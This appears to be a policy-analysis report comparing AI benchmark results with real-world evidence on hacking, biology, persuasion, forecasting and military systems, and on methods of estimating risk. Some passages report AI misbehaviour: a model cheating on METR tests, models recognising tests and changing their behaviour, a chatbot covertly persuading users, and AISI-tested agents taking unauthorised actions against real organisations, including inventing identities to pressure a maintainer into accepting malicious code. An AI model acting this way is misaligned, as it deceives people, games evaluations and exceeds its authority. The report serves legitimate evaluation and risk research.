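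Militaries could improve the middle measure soonest. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. He thinks whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. A force could find out whether its mistakes were becoming more or less common by recording the age of the data behind every strike, the time a person spent on the strike and what the weapon hit.

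## Why tests and practice disagree

AI systems matched or beat people in most of the six cases, but they did not clearly change how beginners performed in a laboratory. The table compares features of the tests that might explain the difference. Biology and military work have two rows each because the results in those fields depended heavily on the kind of test.

| | Automatic scoring | Opponent reacts | Length of task | Human baseline | Setting | AI result |
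|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work (GDPval) | No, professionals judge | No | 7 hours | Experienced professionals | Real work, files supplied | Won or tied 74% |
| Penetration testing | Partly, people check findings | No, staff let attacks continue | 10 hours | Ten professionals | Live network | Beat nine of ten |
| Simulated network (Zero Energy) | Yes | No | 15 hours for the AI | None | Simulation | 12 successes in 12 runs |
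| Biology on paper | Yes | No | Up to 30 minutes per question | Virologists | Written questions | Above the expert average |
| Biology in the laboratory | No, staff judge samples | No | Eight weeks | Beginners without AI | Real laboratory | No clear benefit |
| Forecasting | Yes, after the event | Rarely | One probability per question | Superforecasters and professionals | Real events | About level |
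| Dogfights | Yes | Yes | Minutes | One experienced pilot | Simulator | Won 5–0 |
| Military planning (DASH 3) | No, officers judge | No | 19 minutes for people | Crews partly outside their specialties | Simulated problems | 97% workable against 48% |

Automatic scoring is the factor most consistently associated with strong AI results. On every task scored by software or by the outcome itself, AI did at least as well as people or, where there was no human comparison, succeeded every time. That makes sense because developers can train a model on a huge number of attempts if a program can mark them, and an agent that can check its own work can fix mistakes before submitting it. Automatic scoring is not essential, though, since AI also did well on office documents and courses of action, which people judged.

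Task length explains much less. The AI's longest solo task, the attack on Zero Energy, was one of those it completed most reliably. The laboratory trial lasted longest and had the weakest result, but it required people to do the physical work and measured their performance rather than the AI's alone.

Of the six cases, only the dogfights had an opponent who reacted throughout, and in those the software had perfect information about the other aircraft. The cases therefore provide very little evidence on how AI copes with an adversary who adapts, which is what a security planner most needs to know.

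Eight rows are too few to separate the effects of these features, especially since the automatically scored tests also tend to be the more artificial ones. Comparisons within a field are more informative, and in those comparisons results usually got worse as the test got closer to practice. Models newer than the one that won or tied 74% of GDPval comparisons produced nothing that Epoch would have accepted from an employee. Incalmo did well on simulated networks but found nothing at Stanford. Forecasting is a partial exception, probably because its test questions already concern real events.

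### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

Tests and practice disagree partly because some tests don't measure the ability they are named for. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

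A reasonable choice of test questions can still mislead. For example, students take the AIME mathematics exam without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on it may still make mistakes with larger numbers, and the exam would not reveal them.

The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out tests that companies release without peer review. Many of the tests that security planners read about are released this way, and they may be better or worse than the average test in the review.

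Two checks from psychology can show whether a test measures what it is meant to. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability. It has discriminant validity if its results agree less with those of tests of different abilities. In an invented example, five candidates are ranked on a practical lock-picking test, a written quiz on lock-picking and a vocabulary test.

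| Candidate | Practical test | Written quiz | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. If d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks and n is the number of candidates, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

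The squared differences add up to 26 for the quiz and the practical test, so ρ is −0.3. They add up to 2 for the quiz and the vocabulary test, so ρ is 0.9. The quiz fails both checks. It seems to measure reading, despite its title, so a burglar who reads badly would get a low score and could be mistaken for a minor threat.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because formatting problems distorted the rankings. Among the rest, capability tests mostly agreed with each other, but a reasoning test often agreed with a knowledge test as closely as with another reasoning test. But two safety benchmarks with the same label, "refusal" or "bias", often ranked the models quite differently.

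Their clearest example is BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so a model could appear less biased when only its reasoning has improved.

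The scoring format also mattered, in some comparisons more than the subject. Benchmarks that relied on an AI judge tended to give similar results whatever they were supposed to measure. But some labels were accurate, since models that scored high on refusing harmful requests tended to score low on avoiding refusals of harmless ones, as expected if both kinds of test work.

Desai and colleagues caution that safety tests may agree weakly because "safety" covers several separate things, not because the tests are bad. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which could make unrelated tests agree. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and reading ability rise together because both increase with age, and model size may play a similar role for AI. Kearns's master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), examined 19 sets of reasoning tasks.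 The average correlation between them fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he removed the effect of model size, so size explains only part of the agreement.

The weak agreement among refusal tests probably matters most to a planner. A high score on one test is poor evidence that a model will refuse an attacker who words the request differently.

### Errors in both directions

AI can look better on a benchmark than it is because it has memorised the answers. Its training data may have included the questions, or something close to them. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models scored significantly lower on new problems of the same kind, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. This can happen even if developers act in good faith. Developers also tend to keep the training methods that raise scores on popular benchmarks, so a model can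 end up suited to a test whose questions it has never seen.

Tidy tasks have a similar effect. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster with AI. They had to write a very basic web server that passed tests they could see. Most software work is unlike this, and the model's training data probably contained many similar programs.

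Grading errors can make AI look better or worse than it is, and SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems with automated marking, had both kinds. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, would reject about half of the AI solutions that had passed. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI contributions. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on their ability.

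The automated marking also rejected good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for most of the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, often after long discussion with colleagues, not to accept every valid solution. The benchmark therefore exaggerated how much usable code the models wrote, while hiding how many problems the best ones could solve.

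Small computing budgets make AI look worse, as on The Last Ones, where models got further with more tokens. The UK AI Security Institute plots progress against tokens spent, which is more useful than a single score because readers can see whether a model was still improving when it reached the token limit. The curves are less certain at high token counts because the institute ran some older models 15 times up to 10 million tokens but only five times up to 100 million.

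### Booz Allen's index and the missing harness

A harness can matter even more than a budget. For the first version of its Cyber Weapon Index, in September 2026, Booz Allen had 18 models attack a company-style network. Each model controlled an attacking machine and typed one command at a time. The firm wanted to measure the models alone, so it gave them no tool menu or other supporting software. The index averages two scores, one for finding flaws in software and one for how far the model got through an intrusion.

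| | Finding flaws | Intrusion | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 |

Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th in Booz Allen's AI threat ranking, but it rivalled Mythos when the firm gave it an attack harness. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* says the harness closed a 67-point gap. That may overstate the harness's effect, because the ranking has no score for the model and harness together, and a harness may help much more with an intrusion than with finding flaws. Still, a planner who had dismissed Sonnet 5 because of its score would have made a serious mistake, and Booz Allen has not measured what the Chinese and open-weight models can do with a good harness.

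Booz Allen also reports in the index that models of every kind scored near the maximum on a flaw that testers had planted in a small program, but that all nine leading models it tested scored zero on a real flaw in a large software library. One of the nine examined the right component and decided it was safe.

The account is confusing, though, because the same paragraph states that Anthropic's leading models did identify the real flaw and that Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. Eight of the 18 models also have an overall score of zero for finding flaws, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect results on the planted one. The contrast between planted and real flaws is plausible, but these numbers support it only weakly. The Next Web also points out that the firm launched a product for disrupting AI attackers alongside the index.

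Refusals lower scores too. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), updated in October, covers 30 models and ranks Claude Opus 5 first. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks because the firm lacked the special accounts needed. Their low intrusion scores therefore reflect the firm's access, not the models' ability. Models that refused to attack would still look for software flaws. In the September tests, OpenAI's general model declined a stealth task that its cybersecurity version carried out. Claude Sonnet 4's refusals at Stanford had also depended on the harness.

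### Models that recognise a test

A model may also notice that it is in a test and change its behaviour. This matters most for tests of what a model chooses to do. Suppose a model would break a security rule in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of test tasks as tests and follows the rule in all of those. Testers would then measure a rate of 2% instead of 10%. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10%.

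Tests of ability are less affected by a model recognising that it is being tested, because a model that recognises a hacking exercise still has to solve it. But recognition could still lower the result if the model holds back, or raise it if the model tries attacks that it would refuse to make on a network it believed to be real. The model might also try to raise its score without doing the task as intended, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated in METR's tests. Testers can reduce the problem by building tests from records of real use and checking whether behaviour changes when they remove the obvious signs of a test.

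### Programmers who thought they were faster

A field experiment is a better check on test results than the absence of disasters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions the argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's release caused no catastrophe. This is weak evidence that the benchmarks were wrong, because harm also depends on a model's safeguards and on how many of its users want to attack anyone.

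In the first half of 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. A random draw decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

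The tools were mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown describes older tools. The more lasting finding is that people felt faster when they were actually slower, because organisations often judge AI tools by asking their users. Economists and machine-learning experts also wrongly expected a speedup, predicting time savings of nearly 40%.

In a follow-up, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers with newer tools. Ten of the developers had taken part in the original trial.

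| | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR believes that AI was by then speeding developers up, but calls the new figures unreliable. Some developers would not take part because they refused to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

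Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI halves the time on five and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds those five from the trial, the trial will find no saving. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it in a comparison group, and trials in other professions will probably have the same problem.

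Other kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes usage data from 22,000 developers. It reports that individuals kept their gains, but that review time, the number of bugs and the rate of incidents all grew several times faster. A manager who measured only how quickly each person wrote code would have missed most of these problems.

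### Persuasion in an experiment and in ordinary use

Research on persuasion has both a strong human baseline and a field experiment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

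AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

Typing gave the AI a large advantage. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The result is good evidence about typed exchanges such as text messages and online chat, but not about spoken arguments. Persuasion also depended more on how many factual claims each side made than on how many were true.

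In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 US voters a chatbot they had built, to use for their own purposes. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue covertly against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

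Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36, about ten times as large.

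The covert effect can be split into two parts:

average effect = share of users reached × effect on those reached

The chatbot made its argument at least once to about 51% of the covert group. Dividing the whole group's effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of roughly 0.07 on the people who saw the argument. So people who never saw it account for only a factor of two in the tenfold gap. The other factor of five comes from the argument's weaker effect on those who did see it, although the uncertainty is wide enough that this factor could be less than three.

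Part of the reason is that covert mentions were shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably mattered too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert mention could be weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the effect on those reached was about 0.14. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had similarly fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9.

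Velez and colleagues tried hard to make covert persuasion work. They chose an issue on which few people have firm views, paid participants to chat, and added news stories and suggested topics when too few conversations touched on the economy. Even then, the subject came up in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Users also found the covert chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but more users would notice.

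These findings apply to a company that secretly steers a general-purpose assistant. A political campaign or a foreign intelligence service that messages people can raise the subject itself, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some already use AI for two-way conversations. Such a sender would still have to hold people's attention. The conversations in which AI beat the debaters lasted a median of 14 minutes, with people who were paid to stay.

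## From test results to estimates of risk

A test result describes what a model did under known conditions. A planner needs to know how often harm will occur and how bad it will be, which also depends on who can get the model, what they want to use it for, and how well their targets are defended. To estimate this, intelligence agencies use expert judgement, AI developers use thresholds fixed in advance, and risk analysts use quantitative models that multiply together estimates for each part of a scenario. Armed forces have separate rules for deciding whether their own AI systems are reliable enough to use.

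### Words with numbers attached

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, later asked colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, he recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*.

British intelligence analysts now choose from a fixed list of terms for likelihood, each with its own probability range. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) calls the list a probability yardstick.

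| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | About 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use these words instead of a figure such as 55% because few of their judgements rest on quantitative data, and a single number would look too precise. But the yardstick only helps readers who know it. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports a quiz in which people disagreed more about the meaning of "realistic possibility" than about any other phrase. A minister who takes the phrase to mean 10% will prepare for a much smaller risk than the analyst had in mind.

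Seven ranges may also be too many to be practical. The US has a similar scale, but a former analyst writes in The Cipher Brief that very few of the thousands of assessments they had worked on used it, and argues that four categories would be enough. Broader categories would be easier to apply but would give planners less information.

Key judgements also get a confidence rating of high, moderate or low, which describes how sound and stable the basis for the probability is. An analyst can have high confidence in a 50% chance that a fair coin will land heads, but should have low confidence in a 50% chance, based on one informant's word, that a rival state has a secret cyber weapon. One more report could move the second figure to 10% or 90%. One objection, in research from the US National Intelligence University, is that the same factors affect both the probability and the confidence rating,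 so readers can't tell what the rating adds. For judgements about AI, the rating would be a useful warning, since new models can make even a careful judgement out of date within months.

### How the NCSC's assessments have held up

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, uses the yardstick in its public assessments. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the following two years. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025, and in 2026 *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extended the outlook to 2028. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the UK defence think tank RUSI, gives one of the judgements for 2028.

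| Published | Judgement | Probability | Events up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | More advanced uses of AI in attacks appear before 2025 | Unlikely | The best-known case came in September 2025 |
| 2025 | More state and criminal groups get AI-enabled intrusion tools | Highly likely | Both kinds of group are using the same cheap tools |
| 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks appear by 2027 | Unlikely | Two models did this on a simulated network without active defenders |
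| 2026 | Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure by 2028 | Likely | Too early to judge |

The 2024 assessment was careful in two respects. It assumed no major breakthrough in AI and advised readers to keep that assumption under review, and it broke down the expected uplift by type of attacker and stage of attack. For example, it forecast that the least skilled attackers would gain most in phishing and nothing in lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). The 2026 experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that the forecast for lateral movement no longer holds, because testers with AI reached the internal network far more often than those without it. However, the participants were trained testers, and the period the assessment covered had already ended.

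The record looks good partly because many of the judgements were safe. Five of the six key judgements in the 2025 assessment include the words "almost certainly", and one of those, that insufficient cyber security will give attackers more opportunity to misuse AI, could hardly turn out wrong. The uncertain judgements are a better test, but there are few of them, and events judged "unlikely" should still happen about three times in ten.

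The judgement on fully automated attacks is also hard to score because it could be about what AI can do or about what attackers actually do. Zero Energy comes close to contradicting the first reading a year early. The evidence on the second is more favourable to the NCSC. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps. That fits the NCSC's forecast that skilled attackers would need to "remain in the loop", although they did much less than the phrase suggests.

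Public statements about an assessment can also leave out its probabilities. The 2028 judgement uses the word "likely", which means a 55% to 75% chance. The headline of the NCSC's news release *Cyber chief* includes the words "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years" but gives no probability.

### The December 2026 judgement, premise by premise

On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC's main judgement is that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into "a proportion" of British company networks, particularly those that do not meet its security standards.

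"Possible" is not a term on the yardstick, and "a proportion" could mean 1% or 60%. At 1%, the judgement is almost certainly true, since weaker agents found serious flaws at Stanford in 2025, but at 60% the evidence is thin. The judgement would be much more useful to a planner if it gave a minimum share of networks and specified whether the attacker starts inside the network.

The judgement depends on several premises, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

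**The newest models can take over a well-designed network.** This is the best-supported premise, because two models took over the network in every completed run on Zero Energy. But both came from OpenAI, and AISI has not yet tested other developers' models on the range.

**Real networks can be easier or harder to attack than the simulated one.** Many are easier because they have default passwords or machines that nobody has updated for years. Others are larger, use cloud services that Zero Energy lacked, or are better defended. GPT-6 Astra failed against every fully hardened target in Irregular's tests. The NCSC allows for these differences by singling out networks below its standards and by warning that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

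Zero Energy provides almost no evidence on whether an attacker can get in, because the models started with internal access. Better evidence comes from real incidents in which AI agents got in through exposed passwords and other basic mistakes.

An attack succeeds only if nobody stops it in time, and the NCSC expects such attacks to be detectable. The median run takes 15 hours, so a company has a good chance of interrupting one if it has staff on duty overnight, but not if nobody reads the alerts until Monday morning.

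To get from "could compromise" to "we should expect", a planner also has to consider whether an attacker will have such a model. Suppose that, for one company, four things are each likely: an attacker has such a model, the attacker gets in, the model can beat the defences, and nobody stops it. If "likely" means 65% and the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.65 to the power of 4, or about 18%, which is "highly unlikely" on the yardstick.

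An average of 18% can hide large differences between companies. If attackers had a 90% chance of success at each step against a fifth of companies and a 50% chance against the rest, the average would still be 18%, but the weakest fifth would suffer over 70% of the breaches. The NCSC's emphasis on organisations below its standards is therefore more useful than its estimate for networks in general.

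The NCSC also thinks open-weight models will likely reach comparable ability during 2027. It bases this on AISI's reporting that these models trail the leaders by four to six months. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so with the same gap an equivalent open-weight model would arrive between mid-March and mid-May. The NCSC's estimate allows more time, which seems right, because an average gap across many tests may not apply to an ability that appeared so suddenly.

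The agency adds that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. That would include its own May 2025 assessment, which was supposed to last until 2027.

### Thresholds that developers set and judge

To set a capability threshold, a developer describes a dangerous level of ability in advance and commits to extra precautions once a model reaches it. This lets the developer decide when to act while estimates of risk are still uncertain, without anyone first having to agree on the exact probability of harm.

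The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels for hacking, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. Constantin reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch.

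Zero Energy closely resembles what the second criterion describes, since the models received a goal and worked out the attack themselves. Whether they met the criterion depends on what counts as "hardened". The range had several gaps in its defences, and Irregular's fully hardened targets were not breached, so a strict reader could argue that the evidence falls just short. OpenAI's decision still makes sense, because unnecessary precautions would do far less harm than treating a Critical model as harmless.

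Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher one if it could help expert teams use novel weapons to cause harm far beyond past catastrophes.

Anthropic has applied the precautions for the lower threshold since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In a small trial of written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, people with that model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people without it. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous, though it did not say the result proved this. Its precautions therefore do not necessarily conflict with the laboratory trial in which beginners gained no clear benefit from AI.

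The two findings don't conflict, because they place the burden of proof differently. Active Site asked whether there was good evidence of a benefit, while Anthropic asked whether there was good evidence that the benefit was too small to matter. The trial's confidence interval is too wide to provide either kind of evidence, so the decision depends on costs. For example, precautions that cost £10 million and prevent a £1 billion disaster are worth taking if the chance of the disaster is above 1%.

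The same reasoning is harder to apply to the higher threshold. Testers cannot ask people to create a new pathogen, so the decision relies more on expert opinion and indirect tests. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached this threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability, which is a reasonable doubt given the one on Zero Energy.

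The main objection to thresholds is that the developer defines them, runs most of the tests, decides whether the model has passed and can change the definitions afterwards. The developer also loses money if it delays a release. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, which weakens the commitment when it would matter most.

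In these cases, OpenAI did declare that a model had reached a threshold, and Anthropic took the precautions because it could not rule out that its model had reached one, so the process is more than a formality. But a "Critical" rating also advertises how powerful a product is, and having to cancel a profitable release because of a threshold would be a harder test of a company's good faith. Outside testing helps, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its launch, though the results did not become public until about two weeks after the launch.

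Independence protects a rating from commercial pressure, but it does not make testers better at predicting the next model. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of the Zero Energy range, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### Multiplying out a scenario

Risk analysts often estimate harm by multiplying four quantities:

expected yearly harm = N × A × p × H

N is the number of groups attacking, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the average harm per success. As an example with invented inputs, suppose criminal groups use AI agents to extort money from medium-sized companies in one country. With the central values, 50 groups make 10,000 attempts in total, and 200 succeed, causing £60 million of harm. The last column shows how the total harm changes when one input varies and the others stay at their central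 values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 25 | 50 | 100 | £30m to £120m |
| Attempts per group | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | £15m to £300m |
| Chance of success | 1% | 2% | 4% | £30m to £120m |
| Harm per success | £100,000 | £300,000 | £900,000 | £20m to £180m |

The number of attempts affects the estimate most because it has the widest range. This is partly a result of the chosen numbers, but a wide range is reasonable because AI makes attempts cheap. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra success on Zero Energy is $168. At that price per attempt, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000, which a successful gang could afford. A human team would have to hire many skilled people to make that many attempts.

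The tests of hacking ability in earlier sections measure only one of the four inputs, the chance of success. Even if AISI could tell a planner the exact chance for real companies, the estimate would still vary twentyfold with the number of attempts. The estimated yearly harm is £1.25 million with all four inputs low and £3.6 billion with all four high. That range is too wide for setting a budget, but it shows the planner which figure to find out next.

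The inputs also affect each other. A gang that makes five times as many attempts will run out of easy targets and set off more alarms. If its success rate halves as a result, the harm rises to £150 million instead of £300 million.

The average harm can mislead as well. An average of about £300,000 could come from 499 breaches that cost £100,000 each and one that costs £100 million. The largest breach then accounts for two thirds of the expected harm, but at 200 breaches a year, about two years in three would have no breach of that size. A planner who based the estimate on one of those years would put the annual harm at £20 million, a third of the true average. This problem is far worse for a biological attack, where almost all the harm would come from extremely rare events, and the harm per success could easily be the largest factor in the risk.

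Counts of actual incidents provide a rough check on risk estimates. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting UK critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations between January and May 2026, or about 40 a month. Anyone proposing a scenario that implied 400 a month for the same period would need to explain why the NCSC had missed most of them. Past counts are a weaker check on forecasts, because a new tool can make them irrelevant.

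### Testing a force's own systems

A force that buys an autonomous weapon has to show that serious failures are rare. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Almost none of the tests in the six cases included such adversaries. Senior officials have to review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before units receive them. A manual from December 2024 adds guidance on operational tests of AI-enabled systems.

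Rare failures take a great many trials to rule out. If a system completes n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

If a system completes a large number of trials, n, without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. To show with that confidence that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The X-62A made 21 test flights in its dogfighting programme. Even if none had involved a dangerous failure, the true rate of such failures could have been as high as 13% per flight, at the same confidence level.

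Software changes make this harder. The directive requires new testing after changes, including those that result from machine learning. Engineers kept changing the X-62A's flight software during those flights, so the early flights are weak evidence about the final version. Simulation can add thousands of trials, but only for conditions its designers thought to include.

The directive also excludes cyber weapons, and it was written for weapon systems rather than planning software. A tool such as Maven, which suggests targets for people to approve, can therefore influence thousands of strikes without going through the same review.

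The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, from November 2024, is broader. It covers every kind of AI in defence, from design to retirement, and makes named senior officers responsible for it. Neither the directive nor JSP 936 sets a maximum failure rate, so each project has to decide how much testing is enough.

That gives the people running a project some of the freedom an AI developer has when it judges its own model. Independent testers are the usual safeguard, but in May 2025 the US defence secretary cut the office that oversees operational testing to 46 people, about half its previous staff.

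### Agents that entered real systems

Events in the summer of 2026 exposed a gap in all of these methods. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. In the largest case, according to METR, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

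AISI's *Incident Report* gives the most detailed figures. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

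| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The overall rate was 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents used the accounts and files it left behind.

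The 8% also doesn't apply to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within its intended limits, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

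None of the estimates described so far would have included this. The NCSC's assessments concern people who use AI to attack, and the thresholds measure what a model can do. Nobody wanted to hurt the software project, so the scenario had no attackers and its expected harm would have been zero. Planners therefore need a separate estimate for the agents that their own organisation or its suppliers run. This should be the number of tasks multiplied by the chance that an agent exceeds its authority and by the harm it could do with the access it has. The potential harm is the easiest of the three to control.

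### The rise in attacks since September

The public evidence on AI-assisted attacks changed within a few weeks. In September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June but that attacks had not risen to match. On 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still had not seen such a rise, even though the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

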